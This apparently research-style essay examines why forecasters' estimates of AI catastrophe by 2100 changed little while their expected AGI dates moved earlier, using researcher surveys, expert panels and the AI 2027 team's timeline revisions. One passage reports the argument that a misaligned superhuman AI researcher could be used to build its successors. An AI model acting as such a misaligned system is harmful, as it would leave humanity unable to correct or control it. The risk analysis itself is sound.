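| Panel superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 (in 2026) |

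The shift in researchers' HLMI date is too large to be chance, but researchers changed their minds much more about this distant, general milestone than about the next few years. The year by which they saw a 10% chance of HLMI moved only from 2029 to 2027. For the 32 specific tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or translating speech, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later.

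The expected dates are not very reliable. Full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, sounds almost the same as HLMI, yet researchers in 2023 expected it to come 69 years later. Their answers also depended on the question format. Those asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Even 34 years was less than the 37 in the combined 2022 forecast, so the format can't explain the shift to earlier dates.

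The panel's dates are conditional. Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median was 80% in both groups. They then estimated the year, assuming that happens. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Multiplying the experts' medians gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The experts gave a 75% chance that AGI will arrive by 2065 if it arrives before 2100, so their overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057 or 2058. These are single forecasts, so they don't show a trend.

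*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027, and its forecasters revised their own dates several times in 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved one forecaster's median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier.

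The largest revision came on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that they all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They used the term for a system so capable that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, the most bullish of the group had given this an even chance before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nine days later, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts said superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

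The forecasters made the November revision mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly due to AI. They took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. The revision reflects a change of mind, since the same people updated their own forecasts, but they are a small group who already expected advanced AI unusually soon.

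*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel, but he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Todd also cites the researcher survey's December 2024 wave, in which the median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

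Surprises like these give forecasters a definite reason to change their expected dates for advanced AI, but estimates of catastrophe have had no comparable test. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment so far. A forecaster could reasonably conclude that AI's abilities were arriving sooner than expected but its effects on the world were not.

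### Why an earlier date adds little risk by 2100

The probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(catastrophe if no AGI)

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI poses no risk of catastrophe without AGI, gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 6% if it does. Her overall estimate of catastrophe is 4.8%. After a year of impressive AI results, she raises the chance of AGI to 95%. Her overall estimate rises to only 5.7%, even though the chance she gives to AGI not arriving has fallen from 20% to 5%.

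Complete certainty would raise her estimate to 6%. Someone who starts out 80% certain can raise their estimate by at most a quarter in this way, whereas someone who starts out 20% certain could raise it fivefold. The panel's median of 80% suggests that many forecasters can raise their estimates only a little this way.

An earlier arrival also leaves more years before 2100 in which a catastrophe could happen. If HLMI arrives in 2060 and brings a constant annual risk that adds up to 5% by 2100, moving its arrival to 2047 raises the total to about 6.6%. If most of the danger comes in the first few years after arrival, the date makes almost no difference, because those years fall before 2100 either way.

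When forecasters expect AGI sooner, their estimates of catastrophe should rise much more for nearer dates than for later ones. A forecaster who raises the chance of AGI by 2030 from 5% to 25% should raise her estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 about fivefold, if her other views haven't changed. This makes the explanation testable, but the 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel asked different people about 2030, so it is still conjecture that forecasters reason this way.

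### Questions in which the date hardly matters

Respondents to the researcher survey answer its long-run question on the assumption that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. Someone who moved their expected date for HLMI from 2060 to 2047 therefore had no reason to change their answer to that question, unless they thought that earlier arrival was more dangerous.

The direct questions about extinction or disempowerment don't include that assumption, but the two versions used in both 2022 and 2023 have no deadline. A researcher can expect HLMI 13 years sooner without thinking it any more likely to arrive eventually. Only answers to the version limited to the next 100 years could reflect this change in timing, and the team first used that version in 2023.

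This explanation is the best supported, because it depends on the questions' wording and not on guesses about what respondents were thinking. It doesn't apply to the panel's questions or to Metaculus's main catastrophe questions, which have deadlines.

### How much speed should matter

Forecasters who have considered the question directly think AGI is more dangerous if it arrives sooner, whereas both explanations assume that the date makes no difference. On Metaculus, estimates of existential risk ranged from 50% if AGI arrives early to 9.3% if it arrives late. The panel's experts put AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress up to 2030 is rapid, five times their figure for slow progress.

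Lifland and colleagues argue more specifically that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. They also expect that if a company built a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method for training it.

Forecasters' estimates of catastrophe under rapid AI progress also reflect other things they expect to come with it, such as an arms race. A forecaster who learns that progress will be rapid should still adopt the estimate they gave for that case.

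The panel's figures show roughly how large the revision should be. Leaving out moderate progress for simplicity, if *w* is the chance of rapid progress, then

P(catastrophe by 2100) = w × 10% + (1 − w) × 2%.

With *w* at 20%, the estimated risk is 3.6%. Doubling *w* to 40% is a large change of mind about AI progress, but it raises the risk by only 1.6 percentage points, to 5.2%. If the November revision persuaded a reader to raise *w* from 20% to 90%, their estimate would rise to 9.2%. Even that increase in *w* may be too large, because AI in the panel's rapid scenario also matches the best humans at physical work.

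The researcher survey could easily have missed a rise of 1.6 points. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 25 points, the change in the mean answer to the general extinction question between 2022 and 2023 has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The mean rose by half a point. Researchers could therefore have revised their estimates consistently without the survey showing it.

The fall in the mean on the long-run question is harder to explain, because earlier dates should have raised it if they had any effect.

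#### Why medians don't combine exactly

The panel's 2% and 10% are medians, so the formula may not give the panel's median overall estimate. In this invented example, three forecasters each raise their estimate of the chance of rapid progress by 20 percentage points.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk at first | Overall risk later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
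| A | 10% | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 10.4% |
| B | 20% | 0.5% | 10% | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| C | 60% | 5% | 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Median | 20% | 2% | 10% | 4.8% | 5.0% |

The first three columns of figures have the same medians as above, so the formula predicts a rise from 3.6% to 5.2%. The median overall estimate rises only from 4.8% to 5.0%, even though A's estimate more than doubles and B's rises by about four fifths. The mean rises from 4.1% to 6.6%.

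### Good news that could have cancelled the effect

Forecasters may have become more worried because they expected advanced AI sooner, and less worried for some other reason. For their overall estimate of catastrophe to stay at 3.6% while the chance they gave to rapid progress rose from 20% to 40%, their estimate of the risk within each scenario would have to fall by about 31%.

The clearest evidence for this comes from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, though only three of its eleven worried experts provided it. They said they had lowered their estimates because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously.

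The researcher survey has no such evidence. The public letters and first moves towards regulation in 2023 may have reassured respondents. Progress on alignment is a less likely reason, because researchers rated Stuart Russell's problem about as difficult and important as they had in 2022.

More recent news could have had a similar effect on other groups. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds.

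The same news could just as easily lead a forecaster to raise their estimate. The employees' statement warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and says the tools for slowing it down don't yet exist. So for most groups, it is conjecture that good news offset the effect of the earlier dates. It would also be quite a coincidence if the two effects were nearly equal, though rounded answers would make a near match look exact.

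### Rounding and inattention

A researcher who thinks the risk is 3.6% one year and 5.2% the next may well write 5% both times, so a median of rounded percentages may not change when many people revise their views slightly. Rounding affects the dates less because the team fits a curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averages the curves, and that average responds to small revisions by many people. Adamczewski points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement.

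The mean catastrophe estimate is therefore fairer to compare with the expected date than the median is. The mean on the general question rose by only half a percentage point, so rounding probably didn't hide a large increase. It could have hidden a small one, which is all the panel's figures give reason to expect.

Respondents may also answer each question separately, without considering what an earlier date implies for the danger. The 69-year gap between the expected dates for HLMI and full automation of labour suggests that many answers depend on what a question brings to mind. Different researchers answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent. But the team assigned the questions at random, so the two groups' answers should not have differed so much if respondents had a settled view of when machines will surpass humans.

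One pattern in the survey suggests that expected dates and risk estimates are connected. In all three waves, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. In 2023 they also gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment. This is only weak evidence, because the two groups differ in many other ways. The team publishes anonymised answers, so an analyst could check whether individuals who gave earlier dates also gave higher risks. If they did not, even within the same region, inattention would become a much stronger explanation.

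### How to separate the explanations

A survey could distinguish between these explanations by repeatedly asking the same people for the chance of rapid progress, the risk under each scenario and the overall risk. Offsetting news would lower their risk estimates for each scenario. If people were ignoring what speed implies, they would give rapid progress a higher chance but leave their estimates of the risk under each scenario and the overall risk unchanged. The panel has already collected separate estimates for slow and rapid progress, so repeating its catastrophe questions would provide much of this evidence.

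The December 2024 wave of the researcher survey could provide evidence sooner. If it included the 100-year version of the extinction question, comparing the answers with those from 2023 would show whether researchers' estimates changed on a question with a deadline. The respondents would still differ between the two waves, and the 2024 answers would be too early to show any effect of the agents of 2026.
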